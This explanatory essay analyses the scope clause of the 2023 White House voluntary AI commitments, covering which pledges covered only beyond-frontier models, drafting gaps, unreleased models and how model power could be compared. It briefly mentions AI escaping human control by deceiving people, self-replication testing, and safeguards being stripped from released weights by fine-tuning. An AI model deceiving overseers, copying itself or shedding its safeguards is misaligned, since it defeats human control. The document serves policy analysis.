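# The scope clause of the 2023 White House AI commitments: why most of the pledges covered only models beyond the existing frontier

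## What did the companies promise, and which promises does the scope clause limit?

The White House AI commitments are eight voluntary promises on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence that technology companies made to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises range from testing AI models for dangerous abilities to labeling AI-made images. The scope clause, a sentence near the top of the text, limits any promise about particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

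The list appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short document that opens with a page of principles. Its wording is the July text, as distinct from a version that the White House issued in September 2023. OpenAI put the same list on its own website, scope clause included. The eight promises are:

1. Red-teaming: test models by deliberately trying to make them behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders.
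2. Information sharing: work toward exchanging knowledge about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with other companies and governments.
3. Model weight security: protect the files that contain a model's abilities from hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Vulnerability bounties: give outsiders a reason to find and report flaws.
5. Watermarking: let people find out whether audio or visual content came from an AI system.
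6. Public reporting: publish what models can and cannot do, and which uses suit them.
7. Societal-risk research: give priority to research on harms such as bias, discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Society's challenges: build and use frontier AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies "intend" these promises to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Nobody is responsible for deciding when that happens. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* notes that the announcement contains no enforcement mechanism. It identifies one indirect route through the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has treated broken public promises as unfair or deceptive practices.

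*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories on public evidence. It notes that nobody had set up a way to monitor them, and that the promises remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

Companies could promise more than the list required, and Microsoft did so on the day of the announcement. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would also support a licensing regime for highly capable models.

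### The wording of the clause

The scope clause applies "where commitments mention particular models". Those commitments "apply only to generative models" that surpass the industry frontier, for example models "overall more powerful than any currently released models". The released models that the White House named as the baseline were GPT-4 (OpenAI), Claude 2 (Anthropic), PaLM 2 (Google), Titan (Amazon) and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 (OpenAI).

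A generative model produces new content, such as text, images, audio or video, by imitating patterns in the data it learned from. The July text doesn't define the term, but Biden's October 2023 executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined generative AI in roughly this way. The clause doesn't cover software that only sorts, scores or forecasts, however capable it is.

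The frontier usually means the most capable AI models existing at a given time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model in July 2023. Under the clause, however, it was part of the baseline and therefore out of scope. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research group GovAI, welcomed the announcement as "explicitly targeting frontier models". That description fits only if "frontier model" means the generation after the current one. The clause also set no measure of power and no date for "current". The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), replaced the industry frontier with the signing company's own most advanced model as the baseline.

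Model weights are the numbers inside a model that help determine its output for a given input, according to the *Glossary* of the NTIA, a US telecommunications and information agency. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), where several researchers annotated the announcement, Tim Fist described them as a software file holding billions to trillions of numbers. Anyone who obtains the file has the model's abilities and can retrain the model, a process called fine-tuning, to bring back behavior that its developer tried to suppress.

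A system card, or model card, is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The July text uses the term "transparency reports", but companies usually publish the kind of information the reporting promise calls for in system cards.

### Five promises with the limit, three without it

The scope clause applies where commitments "mention particular models". The sensible reading is that this phrase refers to duties that attach to individual models, which the drafters marked with the words "in scope" or "within scope". Five of the eight promises contain one of these phrases. Read literally, the clause would limit none of the promises, because the only model names in the list are in the clause itself.

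| Promise | Words that carry the limit | Further conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | "new models within scope" | The release is public and "major" |
| Information sharing | None | None |
| Model weight security | "models in scope" | The weights are unreleased |
| Vulnerability bounties | "systems within scope" | None, but companies have an alternative without the limit |
| Watermarking | "systems within scope" | The system is publicly available and came out after the watermark; the content is audio or visual and could pass for real |
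| Public reporting | "releases within scope" | The release is new, public and "significant" |
| Societal-risk research | None | None |
| Society's challenges | None | None |

The red-teaming promise is the most detailed. Companies undertake to develop a testing regime that draws on independent experts and gives attention to five areas:

- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- hacking
- a model's use of tools and control of physical systems
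- self-replication, meaning a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

The companies promise adversarial testing, or red-teaming, "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The commitments don't define "major", so in practice each company judges whether its own release qualifies. The companies also commit to research on testing methods, on interpretability (how an AI system reaches its decisions) and on making systems harder to misuse. This research doesn't depend on a particular model being in scope.

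The companies stated no consequence for a bad test result. Ee and O'Brien observed that the companies did not say how red-teaming would inform a decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would see the final version or an earlier one. A company could therefore test an in-scope model, find serious problems, report them and release the model anyway without breaking the red-teaming promise as written.

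Public reporting applies to "all new significant model public releases within scope". A company owes no report on a model that is not new, or not significant, or not public, or not beyond the frontier. "Significant" is as loose as "major", and it's unclear whether an updated version of an existing model is "new". For a model that meets every condition, the report should include:

- the safety evaluations that the company ran
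- limitations serious enough to affect which uses are appropriate
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial tests of whether the model was fit to deploy

Companies may leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The reporting conditions also affect red-teaming, because companies promise to disclose their red-teaming procedures in the same reports. If they owe no report, there is no obvious place to disclose those procedures.

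The companies promised to treat "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope" as core intellectual property. They agreed to give access only to people whose jobs require it, run a program to detect insider threats, and store and work with the weights in a secure environment. Weights remain unreleased when a company sells access to a model over the internet but keeps the file to itself, so the duty continues after the product launches.

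The commitment to protect a model's weights ends if the company deliberately publishes them. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this "a gaping hole", because other people can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public. He pointed to Meta's Llama 2, a language model released the week before his comment. An uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day.

A company can keep the bounty promise in two ways, and the scope clause limits only the first. It can set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" for "systems within scope", to reward people who responsibly disclose weaknesses such as unsafe behavior. Or it can include AI systems in its "existing bug bounty programs", through which software firms already pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

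The watermarking pledge has the most conditions. It covers content from "publicly available systems within scope introduced after the watermarking system is developed". The pledge sets no deadline for developing the watermark, so every system a company launches before then stays exempt. Text is also exempt, as are sounds and images that people can readily tell from reality, such as the default voice of an AI assistant. The scope clause names DALL-E 2 as the comparison for images, but none of the five models it lists generated audio or video. Wang and colleagues counted eight of the sixteen signatories that developed models with audio or visual output, and the others met the promise by default.

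The promises to share information, research societal risks and help address society's challenges have no scope limit. Two of them do use the word "frontier". The companies promised to share standards for "frontier AI safety" and to support research on "frontier AI systems" that could help with problems such as early cancer detection. In both cases, the word describes a field of work and doesn't limit the promise to certain models.

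These three promises are broad, but a company would have trouble breaking them. The information-sharing promise requires each company to establish or join a forum, which "can facilitate" the exchange of information. Wang and colleagues gave all sixteen companies credit for joining one, because all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. They gave only OpenAI and Anthropic credit for sharing information with the government. Under the promise on societal risks, companies "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children, and Wang and colleagues doubted whether commitments this broad mean anything. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

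The clause limits five of the eight promises, but that count understates its effect. Those five include nearly all the duties that an outsider could check against a specific product, such as testing a model, publishing a report on it and marking the images it generates. Davis Wright Tremaine slightly overstated the clause's effect when it told clients that the commitments "will apply only to the next generation of generative AI models". A company that withdrew from every safety forum in August 2023 would have broken its promise whether or not it had released a new model.

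### Gaps in the drafting

The clause sets a test for models, but the bounty and watermarking promises apply it to systems. The executive order that the White House issued three months later defined an AI model as a component of an information system, and an AI system as any software, hardware, application or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI. A chatbot is a system that contains at least one model, along with an interface, filters and perhaps a search tool.

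The obvious fix, counting a system as in scope when the model inside it is, works for a chatbot with a single model. It works badly for a product that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model, where only the strong one exceeds the baseline. An older model that a company connects to new tools is a harder case. The model fails the test because it hasn't changed, yet the system can now do things it couldn't do before. The drafters knew about this kind of gain, because their list of red-teaming topics includes "the effects of system interaction and tool use", but they didn't account for it in the scope clause.

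The bounty promise is also ambiguous, because the option of using an existing bug bounty program refers only to "AI systems", without specifying whether that means all of a company's systems or just some. If it means all of them, this option is wider than offering new bounties, since a company that chooses it must cover products that the scope clause would otherwise exempt. The option is narrower if it means only some systems, because a company could then add an old chatbot to its program, leave out its newest model and claim to have kept the promise. The wording allows this second reading, although it defeats the purpose of the promise, since the drafters were worried about the newest model.

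Wang and colleagues scored the two options separately, giving one point for having bounties, contests or prizes and another for including AI systems in an existing program. That measures effort reasonably well, but it is stricter than the commitment's text, where "or" lets a company do just one.

Some of the promises have titles that are broader than the paragraphs below them. The red-teaming title refers to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" and the reporting title to "model or system capabilities", but the limits appear only in the paragraphs. The title on weights covers "proprietary and unreleased" ones, while its paragraph covers only unreleased weights of models in scope. The paragraphs are more specific and presumably govern, but someone who read only the titles would think the companies had promised much more.

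### The public summary

Most people who heard about the commitments heard a version close to their titles. The White House's fact sheet for the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), listed the same eight promises in plain language but left out the scope clause. It said the companies would have both insiders and outsiders test the security of "their AI systems before their release". It also said they would tell the public what their AI systems can and cannot do, and which uses are suitable or unsuitable. Neither sentence includes the word "major", "significant" or "new", or indicates that the systems then on the market were exempt.

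The fact sheet is also more definite about timing. It says companies will test their systems "before their release." In the July text, companies commit to red-teaming "for" major public releases, and the reader has to infer from the mention of fitness for deployment that the testing comes first.

Biden's speech that day was just as broad. He called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and said that companies have an obligation to make sure their technology is safe before releasing it, which means testing their systems and "making the results of these assessments public" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The opening page of the July text has nearly the same passage. Both passages describe what companies ought to do, as an "obligation" or a "duty", whereas the fact sheet presents the broad version as what the companies had agreed to.

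The fact sheet also omits a limit on the watermarking pledge. In it, companies promise to ensure that "users know when content is AI generated", but Ee and O'Brien noticed that the detailed version of the pledge covered only audio and visual content. Caleb Withers of CNAS regretted that text was left out, because the most powerful systems of the time mainly produced text.

The White House published the clause in the full list of commitments, and the Associated Press picked up the limit straight away. In a story that ran in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023), it reported that the pledge "mostly only applies" to models beyond the frontier. "Mostly" is about right, since three of the promises have no limit. Fist drew attention to the clause three days after the announcement and located it "in an accompanying document".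 The fact sheet, which had little room for qualifications, left out the clause, which exempted every model then on sale from the testing and reporting promises. Someone who read only the fact sheet could reasonably have believed that the commitments now required OpenAI to publish a safety report on GPT-4.

### Models that stay inside the company

Several of the limits depend on whether a model is released. That may have seemed a small matter in 2023, because companies made money by selling access to their best models and so would normally release a strong one before long. By late 2026 that assumption had weakened. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release.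 Mills also reported that people inside the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

An unreleased model more powerful than any released one would almost certainly be in scope. The July clause compares a new model with released models, so a company's private models do not raise the threshold. But three of the commitments also depend on release. The red-teaming regime covers "major public releases", reports are due on "model public releases", and watermarks go on the output of "publicly available systems". A company that never releases the model has none of these obligations, even if the model is the most powerful in existence and its own staff use it every day.

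The bounty promise has no such condition, so as written it covers internal systems. But outsiders can't find flaws in those systems unless the company gives them access. The information-sharing promise also covers unreleased systems, and it expressly includes "dangerous or emergent capabilities". Under that promise, a company that discovers such a capability in an internal model must "work toward" telling other companies and governments about it, with no deadline or required content.

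That leaves model weight security, the only one of the eight promises written with unreleased models in mind. It covers theft and leaks of a model, but not what the model does while the company is running it, and by 2026 that risk was no longer theoretical. Mills attributed some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and extends to its own use of its models. That is a wider duty than Anthropic accepted in 2023, when the testing and reporting promises were both tied to public release.

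Partial release is harder to classify. Mills describes one idea in which the strongest models stay within the leading companies and outsiders get access through products for enterprise work, science and mathematics. The July text leaves open whether selling a product to selected businesses counts as a "public release" of the model behind it. A company that wanted to avoid publishing a report could fairly argue that such a sale does not count.

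Outsiders also have little evidence on whether companies keep their promise to secure model weights, which does cover internal models. Wang and colleagues searched for public documents up to the end of 2024 and found that eleven of the sixteen signatories had published nothing that earned a point for weight security. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a program against insider threats. These scores do not prove that security was lax. Companies agreed to publish such information under only one of the eight promises, the one on reporting, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help people steal them.

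## Which released systems did the clause leave out, and was that defensible?

The scope clause exempted every generative model that the public could use on the day the companies signed, because it limited most of the pledges to models more powerful than any already released. The five systems that the White House named were only examples. Weaker products from the same companies were also exempt, including the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The table lists the five named systems first, then three other well-known ones.

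| System | Maker | Release | Main use in July 2023 | Safety material already public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | Chat, writing and coding, in the paid version of ChatGPT and in Microsoft's Bing | System card |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | Chatbot, also sold to businesses | Model card |
| PaLM 2 | Google | May 2023 | Text model behind the Bard chatbot | Technical report with a model card |
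| Titan | Amazon | Announced April 2023 | Text and search models for business customers | Nothing comparable |
| DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | April 2022 | Making images from written descriptions | System card |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | November 2022, in ChatGPT | Free version of ChatGPT | Short list of limitations |
| Pi | Inflection | May 2023 | Chatbot designed as a personal companion | Ability scores for its model, but no system card |
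| Llama 2 | Meta | 18 July 2023 | Language model that outsiders could download and adapt | Research paper with a model card |

Titan was an odd choice for a list of "currently released models", since only selected customers could use it in July.

Some companies had already done some of the promised work on systems the clause left out. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described tests by more than 50 outside experts, including a test of whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Meta reported that more than 350 people had taken part in red-teaming Llama 2. OpenAI had run a bug bounty program since April, though it didn't pay for prompts that got around a model's safeguards. Amazon and Inflection had published much less, so the public would have learned the most about Titan and Pi if the reporting promise had covered existing products.

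Lawyers noticed that much of what the companies pledged was already established practice. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) described red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* asked whether the commitments would force companies to publish more about their models than they would like. The commitments did not do so for the models then on the market.

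With White House encouragement, Google and OpenAI also agreed to have their systems tested in August at DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023), an NPR report, gave the event as an example of the promise to have systems tested before release. The hackers probably worked on models already in use. If so, the event was a poor example, because the promise didn't apply to those models.

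Microsoft showed that a signatory could make commitments about its current products. In a separate document dated 19 July, Microsoft (2023) said it would continue to test its AI systems "prior to release and on an ongoing basis", without limiting this to models beyond the existing frontier. For high-risk systems, it also promised red-teaming by experts independent of the product team.

### What the exemption changed

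Deleting the clause would have added only two duties toward products already on sale: protecting their unreleased weights and offering bounties for flaws in them. The promises on red-teaming, reporting and watermarking would still not have covered GPT-4, because their other conditions limit them to later releases.

The exemption for weights is the harder one to justify. The weights of GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 were among the most valuable files in the industry, yet the commitments contained no promise to guard them. Tim Fist of CNAS, a security think tank, pointed out that companies have a financial motive to protect weights because training a frontier system costs tens of millions of dollars. That makes the gap less alarming, but it also means the companies could have included existing weights at little extra cost.

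The clause made more difference to future models that would be no better than existing ones. Without it, a signatory that later released a new model, such as a smaller, cheaper chatbot, might well have had to test it and report on it. The clause exempted such models from both, however many people used them.

### Narrow systems and open weights

Fist noted on 24 July that the commitments would not apply to released systems that were "less capable or as capable" as GPT-4, which he called the best general-purpose system of the day. It seemed to him that they would also leave out narrow systems, which lack GPT-4's breadth. He was right to hedge, because the clause doesn't mention narrow systems, but a model that does one thing superbly is hard to describe as "overall more powerful" than GPT-4. Image generators are an exception, because the clause compares them with DALL-E 2 instead.

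Some narrow systems are dangerous. Caleb Withers, also of CNAS, described how researchers had "inverted" a drug-discovery AI tool so that it proposed chemical weapons instead. The tool produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, according to Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that makes the fullest case for rules aimed at the most advanced models. They still left narrow models out of their proposal. They reasoned that someone who builds a model to find toxic compounds can foresee the harm, so targeted laws and liability suit such cases better.

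Fist agreed that narrow systems need regulation, but he thought voluntary commitments from their makers would be "near impossible" to secure because so many more organizations can build such systems. That explains why the White House couldn't sign up every maker, but not why the seven companies that made the commitments promised nothing about their own narrow systems.

Llama 2 was out of scope because it was weaker than GPT-4, as Meta acknowledged in its own paper. But Meta had published the model's weights and could not take them back. Paul Scharre saw a "gaping hole" in the promise on weight security, so widening the scope clause to cover Llama 2 would not have closed it.

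Bounties also work less well for a model whose weights have been released. When a company keeps the weights and sells access, it can fix a reported flaw for everyone. Michael Depp of CNAS noted that users of Llama 2 would have to patch their own copies, so a badly handled report could alert attackers to the weakness.

Meta's experience with the first LLaMA had shown how fast a model can spread. Anderljung and colleagues recount that in February 2023 Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 to retrain LLaMA on the output of an OpenAI model, to try to recreate ChatGPT. They later took their model offline because of cost and safety concerns.

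Anderljung and colleagues saw that open release weakens a frontier-only rule, because someone could download a model below the threshold and train it further until it crosses the threshold. One remedy they suggested was minimal requirements for openly releasing models somewhat below the threshold. The July text includes no such requirements.

Defenders of open release reasonably reply that free access to weights lets academics study large models and helps the public hold developers to account. Anderljung and colleagues themselves call it potentially "an important public good". The signatories also disagreed about open release. Ee and O'Brien observed that Meta had published some of its most advanced models while most of the others were more reluctant, and they were not surprised that the announcement contained no common position. Meta would probably not have signed a pledge that restricted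 models like Llama 2.

### Readers who missed the limit

Some commentators thought the clause covered the models it exempted. Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes the e-Discovery Team blog, said the commitments applied to "Only these models, or models more advanced than these", meaning GPT-4 and the other four. On that reading, OpenAI had promised to protect GPT-4's weights, but the actual text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. *White House Obtains Commitments to Regulation of Generative AI* (Losey, 2023) also applied the limit to all eight promises, although three of them don't have it.

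A quick reader can easily mistake the five names for a list of what the clause covers, because they come at the end of a long parenthesis, after the word "including".

The Associated Press seems to have made its account more precise during the day. An early version of its story, which PBS published as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), described outside oversight of "commercial" AI. A later version, which Carrier Management published, described oversight of "the next generation of AI systems".

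### The case for stopping at the frontier

Developers train foundation models on broad data, and other people can adapt them to many tasks. Anderljung and colleagues wanted special rules for any that might threaten public safety on a large scale, such as a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon or one that escapes human control by deceiving people. They judged that the models already in use did not yet appear to have such abilities, but that regulators should assume the next generation might.

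They favored watching the strongest models because new abilities are hard to predict. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but a particular skill can appear suddenly. Researchers had seen this with tasks as different as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some critics think these jumps are an illusion created by all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues answered that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

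If that is right, a company learns much more about new dangers by testing a model stronger than any yet released than by testing another model of GPT-3.5's strength. Red-teaming for weapons or self-replication also requires scarce experts, which is a good reason to have them focus on the strongest models.

Fist estimated that the seven signatories included most of the organizations with the skill and supercomputers to work at the frontier, so a promise about frontier models could cover most of the relevant developers with only seven signatures.

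The third argument concerns smaller developers. Anderljung and colleagues wanted clear exemptions for models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, so that rules would not overburden small and academic developers. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, raised a related concern, telling NPR that established firms can "game" such arrangements while newcomers have no say. A frontier-only limit partly addresses that concern, because a start-up with a modest model would have no new obligations.

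Sparing small firms is a weak defense of the July text, however, because the commitments bound only companies that chose to sign. Six of the seven signatories were either giants or leading AI labs, and Inflection, the smallest, had just raised $1.3 billion. The argument is a better reason to copy the limit into a law, which would bind everyone.

The companies had an interest in which models the clause covered. The white paper *Frontier AI regulation* (2023) had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and OpenAI posted it on its website on 6 July, fifteen days before signing the commitments. Fist, who called the clause's subject "an important category of AI systems to regulate", was a co-author. None of this refutes the argument or shows that the drafters took the clause from the paper. The paper also warns that companies' expertise can bias regulation in the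 industry's favor.

### Was release good evidence of safety?

The clause resembles an option in the paper's appendix, in which regulators could take the most capable models "shown not to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities" and regulate only models that exceed them. The reasoning is that if model A is safe, and model B should perform worse than A, then B is probably safe too. The clause also compares models with a baseline, but a model joined that baseline because a company had released it, whether or not anyone had shown it to be harmless.

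Some of the paper's authors preferred a definition closer to the clause. They would have applied the rules to developers who pursue new and broad capabilities, for example by using more computing power than any deployed system had needed. Under this definition, regulators would not have to judge in advance whether a model is dangerous. It is a sensible way to choose which models to examine first, but it doesn't show that the models left out are safe.

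According to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), some key officials regarded the first wave of AI releases as reckless, and the White House admitted it couldn't tell whether a given AI product was safe. Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, called this "a bad place to be in". It's awkward to think companies released their products recklessly while treating release as the point where concern can stop.

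A defender could reply that public use is a form of testing. By July, millions of people had tried GPT-4 without causing a catastrophe, and Anderljung and colleagues agreed that developers had learned a great deal about their models from gradual release. They suggested that a model whose assessment was inconclusive might be labelled clean if no clear evidence of severe risk emerged during a monitoring period of, for example, twelve months. Of the eight systems in the table, only DALL-E 2 had been out that long. GPT-4 had been out for four months and Claude 2 for ten days.

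A released model can become more capable when it is connected to new tools, or when customers retrain it on specialized data or find better ways to phrase a request. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues recommended repeating a lighter version of the risk assessment on deployed models, perhaps every three months, and again before any large update. The July text includes no repeat assessments, even for a model that was in scope when it came out.

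Their case therefore supports stricter duties for new frontier models, but not exempting GPT-4 from all duties. They also said companies could adopt versions of their standards for current models.

### Present harms and cheap promises

In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023), Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the references to tool use and self-replication did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She was criticizing the list of red-teaming topics and didn't mention the scope clause. But her objection applies more strongly to the clause, since people can be harmed only by systems that somebody is using. She and Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, looked instead to the Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an investigation into OpenAI that month.

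Pi illustrates a risk that has little to do with a model's capability. Losey warned that chatbots designed to be a person's best friend carry special dangers of misuse. The risk that a lonely user will be exploited depends more on the product's design and its users than on whether it outperforms GPT-4.

Supporters of the frontier approach accept all of this. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that frontier rules would complement that work. Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, an account of workshops held that summer, said that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not arise mainly from the most advanced systems. Policymakers who looked only at the frontier would neglect these harms. The promise on societal risks was exempt from the scope limit, but it did not require companies to test or fix any particular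 product. The United States also had no general AI law in July 2023 for frontier rules to complement.

The other complaint is that the commitments placed little burden on the companies. The White House fact sheet said the companies had chosen to undertake them "immediately", but the five limited promises required nothing for any product then on the market. At most, they could have required the companies that day to protect the weights of a stronger model still in development. Losey thought the commitments covered more than they did, but still concluded that they confirmed what the companies were already doing.

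Others saw value in the commitments. A White House official told reporters that they would in some cases change what the companies did, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, told the Associated Press that letting red-teamers try to break a company's models, and then sharing the methods with competitors, was "a pretty significant commitment". Paul Barrett of New York University welcomed the pledge in VentureBeat because companies would test new models before release instead of waiting for problems to surface among the public.

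They have a point, because a promise that requires no work today can require a lot later, and a company finds it easier to change its plans for the next model than to redo its work on the last one. How much work the promise would require depended on how many later models were in scope. Limiting the promise to new frontier models was defensible for demanding duties, such as expert testing for weapons risks, but not for weight security and bounties, which could have covered existing products without slowing anyone down.

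The drafters could also have chosen a middle course. Toner and Fist distinguish a "thin" frontier, which contains only models with unprecedented abilities or scale, from a "thicker" one that includes some models slightly behind the best. The clause uses the thin version. If it had covered models "as powerful as" the industry frontier, it would have included GPT-4 from the first day and any later model that matched GPT-4, while still exempting small developers' models.

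### No public explanation

No negotiator appears to have explained in public why the clause set its limit where it did, though several had the chance. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, stressed implementation and the need for legislation in an NPR interview about the commitments. Reports of the official's call with journalists on 20 July don't mention the clause. Kent Walker of Google called the day a milestone, and Nick Clegg of Meta spoke of transparency "as we develop new AI models", which is consistent with the clause but doesn't explain it.

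Civil-society groups didn't press for an explanation either. Their objections in July were mostly about enforcement and about who had been in the room:

- Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, in EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), said that voluntary commitments were not enough and called for enforceable rules.
- Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, found the text vague on accountability and timelines, and wanted outside groups to help set the standards.
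- Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute objected to a "closed-door deliberation with corporate actors".
- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, recalled the "lip service" that companies had paid to social media safety.

None of them mentioned that the promises on testing and reporting left out every product then in use, perhaps partly because the fact sheet didn't mention this limit either.

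OpenAI came closest to giving a rationale. In *Moving AI governance forward*, its policy chief, Anna Makanju, linked the commitments to the laws that governments were considering for "highly capable AI systems". In the same statement, OpenAI promised governance practices tailored to "highly capable foundation models like the ones that we produce", but GPT-4, the most capable model it had released, was exempt.

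## How could anyone tell that a model was "overall more powerful"?

The full July list of commitments requires a comparison between models but gives no method for making it. It specifies no measure of power, so a company could pick its own tests. It also doesn't specify who decides, which in practice left each company to determine whether its own new model was in scope. And it sets no margin, so it's unclear whether a model that barely beats the baseline counts.

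These gaps don't matter when one model is far ahead of another. *Gemini* (2023), a report by Google's Gemini Team, lists results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight text tests. GPT-4 scores higher on all eight, so it is clearly more powerful even without a definition. The gaps matter when models are close together, as the leading ones often are.

### What the words could mean

"Powerful" could refer to what a model can do, to its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), or to the harm it could cause. Ability is the most natural meaning, and Tim Fist of CNAS read the clause that way in July 2023. Training compute contributes to ability but isn't the same thing.

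If "more powerful" meant "riskier", a company would have to assess a model's dangers to find out whether it had promised to assess them. That makes the risk reading circular, although it does fit the red-teaming promise, which is largely about dangers such as weapons and hacking.

"Overall" implies that strengths can make up for weaknesses, so a model that is worse at translation can still be more powerful overall if it is much better at math. This counts against requiring a new model to be better at everything, but the word does not specify how much better at math the model must be to make up for worse translation.

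The "industry frontier" presumably leaves out unreleased models, since the parenthesis in the clause compares new models only with released ones. If unreleased models counted, a model could be more powerful than every released model and still not exceed the frontier. A company also has no way to measure its model against a rival's secret one.

That parenthesis begins with "e.g.", so strictly it is only an example of the test. Davis Wright Tremaine replaced "e.g." with "which means", turning the example into the definition. The change makes little difference, since it's hard to imagine a model that surpasses the industry frontier without surpassing the released models.

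The five named models are only examples on either reading, so a new model that was overall more powerful than all five but less powerful than a sixth released model would be out of scope.

Ee and O'Brien described the covered models as "general-purpose". The clause doesn't use that term, although "overall" suggests something similar.

### Three ways to compare two models

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model is more powerful than the best released one. The figures below are invented.

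| | Released model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge test | 90 | 80 |
| Math test | 60 | 68 |
| Coding test | 60 | 68 |
| Average of the three | 70 | 72 |
| Training compute (10²⁵ operations) | 2 | 1 |

- **Dominance:** the new model must win on every measure. It loses on knowledge, so it is out of scope. The released model doesn't dominate either.
- **Weighted index:** the new model's combined score must be higher. With equal weights it wins by 72 to 70, so it is in scope.
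- **Compute proxy:** the new model's training compute must be larger. It used half as much, so it is out of scope, and the released model counts as the more powerful one.

The index result also depends on the weights. If knowledge counts for half the total and the other two tests for a quarter each, the released model scores higher, by 75 to 74.

A model that beat every released model on every test would be hard to dispute as more powerful, but such dominance is rare. The new model would have to beat the best released model at coding, the best at translation and so on. GPT-4 did not dominate even the weaker models on the White House list. *Gemini* reports that Claude 2 scored 70% on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, while GPT-4 scored 67%. A company could also avoid the promises by finding a single test on which a released model beat its new one.

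Compute is a practical measure because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. This matters for the promise on weight security, since a company has to decide how to guard a model's weights before it can measure what the finished model can do. Several later laws use compute thresholds. But compute is a weak way to interpret "overall more powerful", because better training methods can produce a stronger model from fewer operations. Many companies also keep secret how much compute they use.

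An index fits the word "overall" best. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the tests and weights, and the July text doesn't specify who.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

Google announced Gemini Ultra, then its most capable model, in December 2023. The Gemini Team wrote that it "outperforms all current models". The main evidence was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, for which *Gemini* reports scores under two prompting methods.

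| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 attempts at reasoning through each question | 90.04% | 87.29% |
| Five sample questions with answers | 83.7% | 86.4% |

In the first method, the model reasons through each question up to 32 times. If enough of the attempts agree, their shared answer counts. Otherwise, the answer the model gives without reasoning counts. In the second method, the model sees five solved questions and then answers directly. On the same test, Gemini Ultra scores higher under the first method and GPT-4 scores higher under the second.

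Both methods are valid. The first is probably more relevant to safety, because someone who wants to misuse a model can also ask it the same question many times. But it is also the method the Gemini Team found worked best for Ultra.

Google's product page compared Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%, noting that the scores came from the two different prompting methods. *Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the achievement misleading for this reason. When both models use the same method, Ultra's lead falls from 3.6 points to less than 3.

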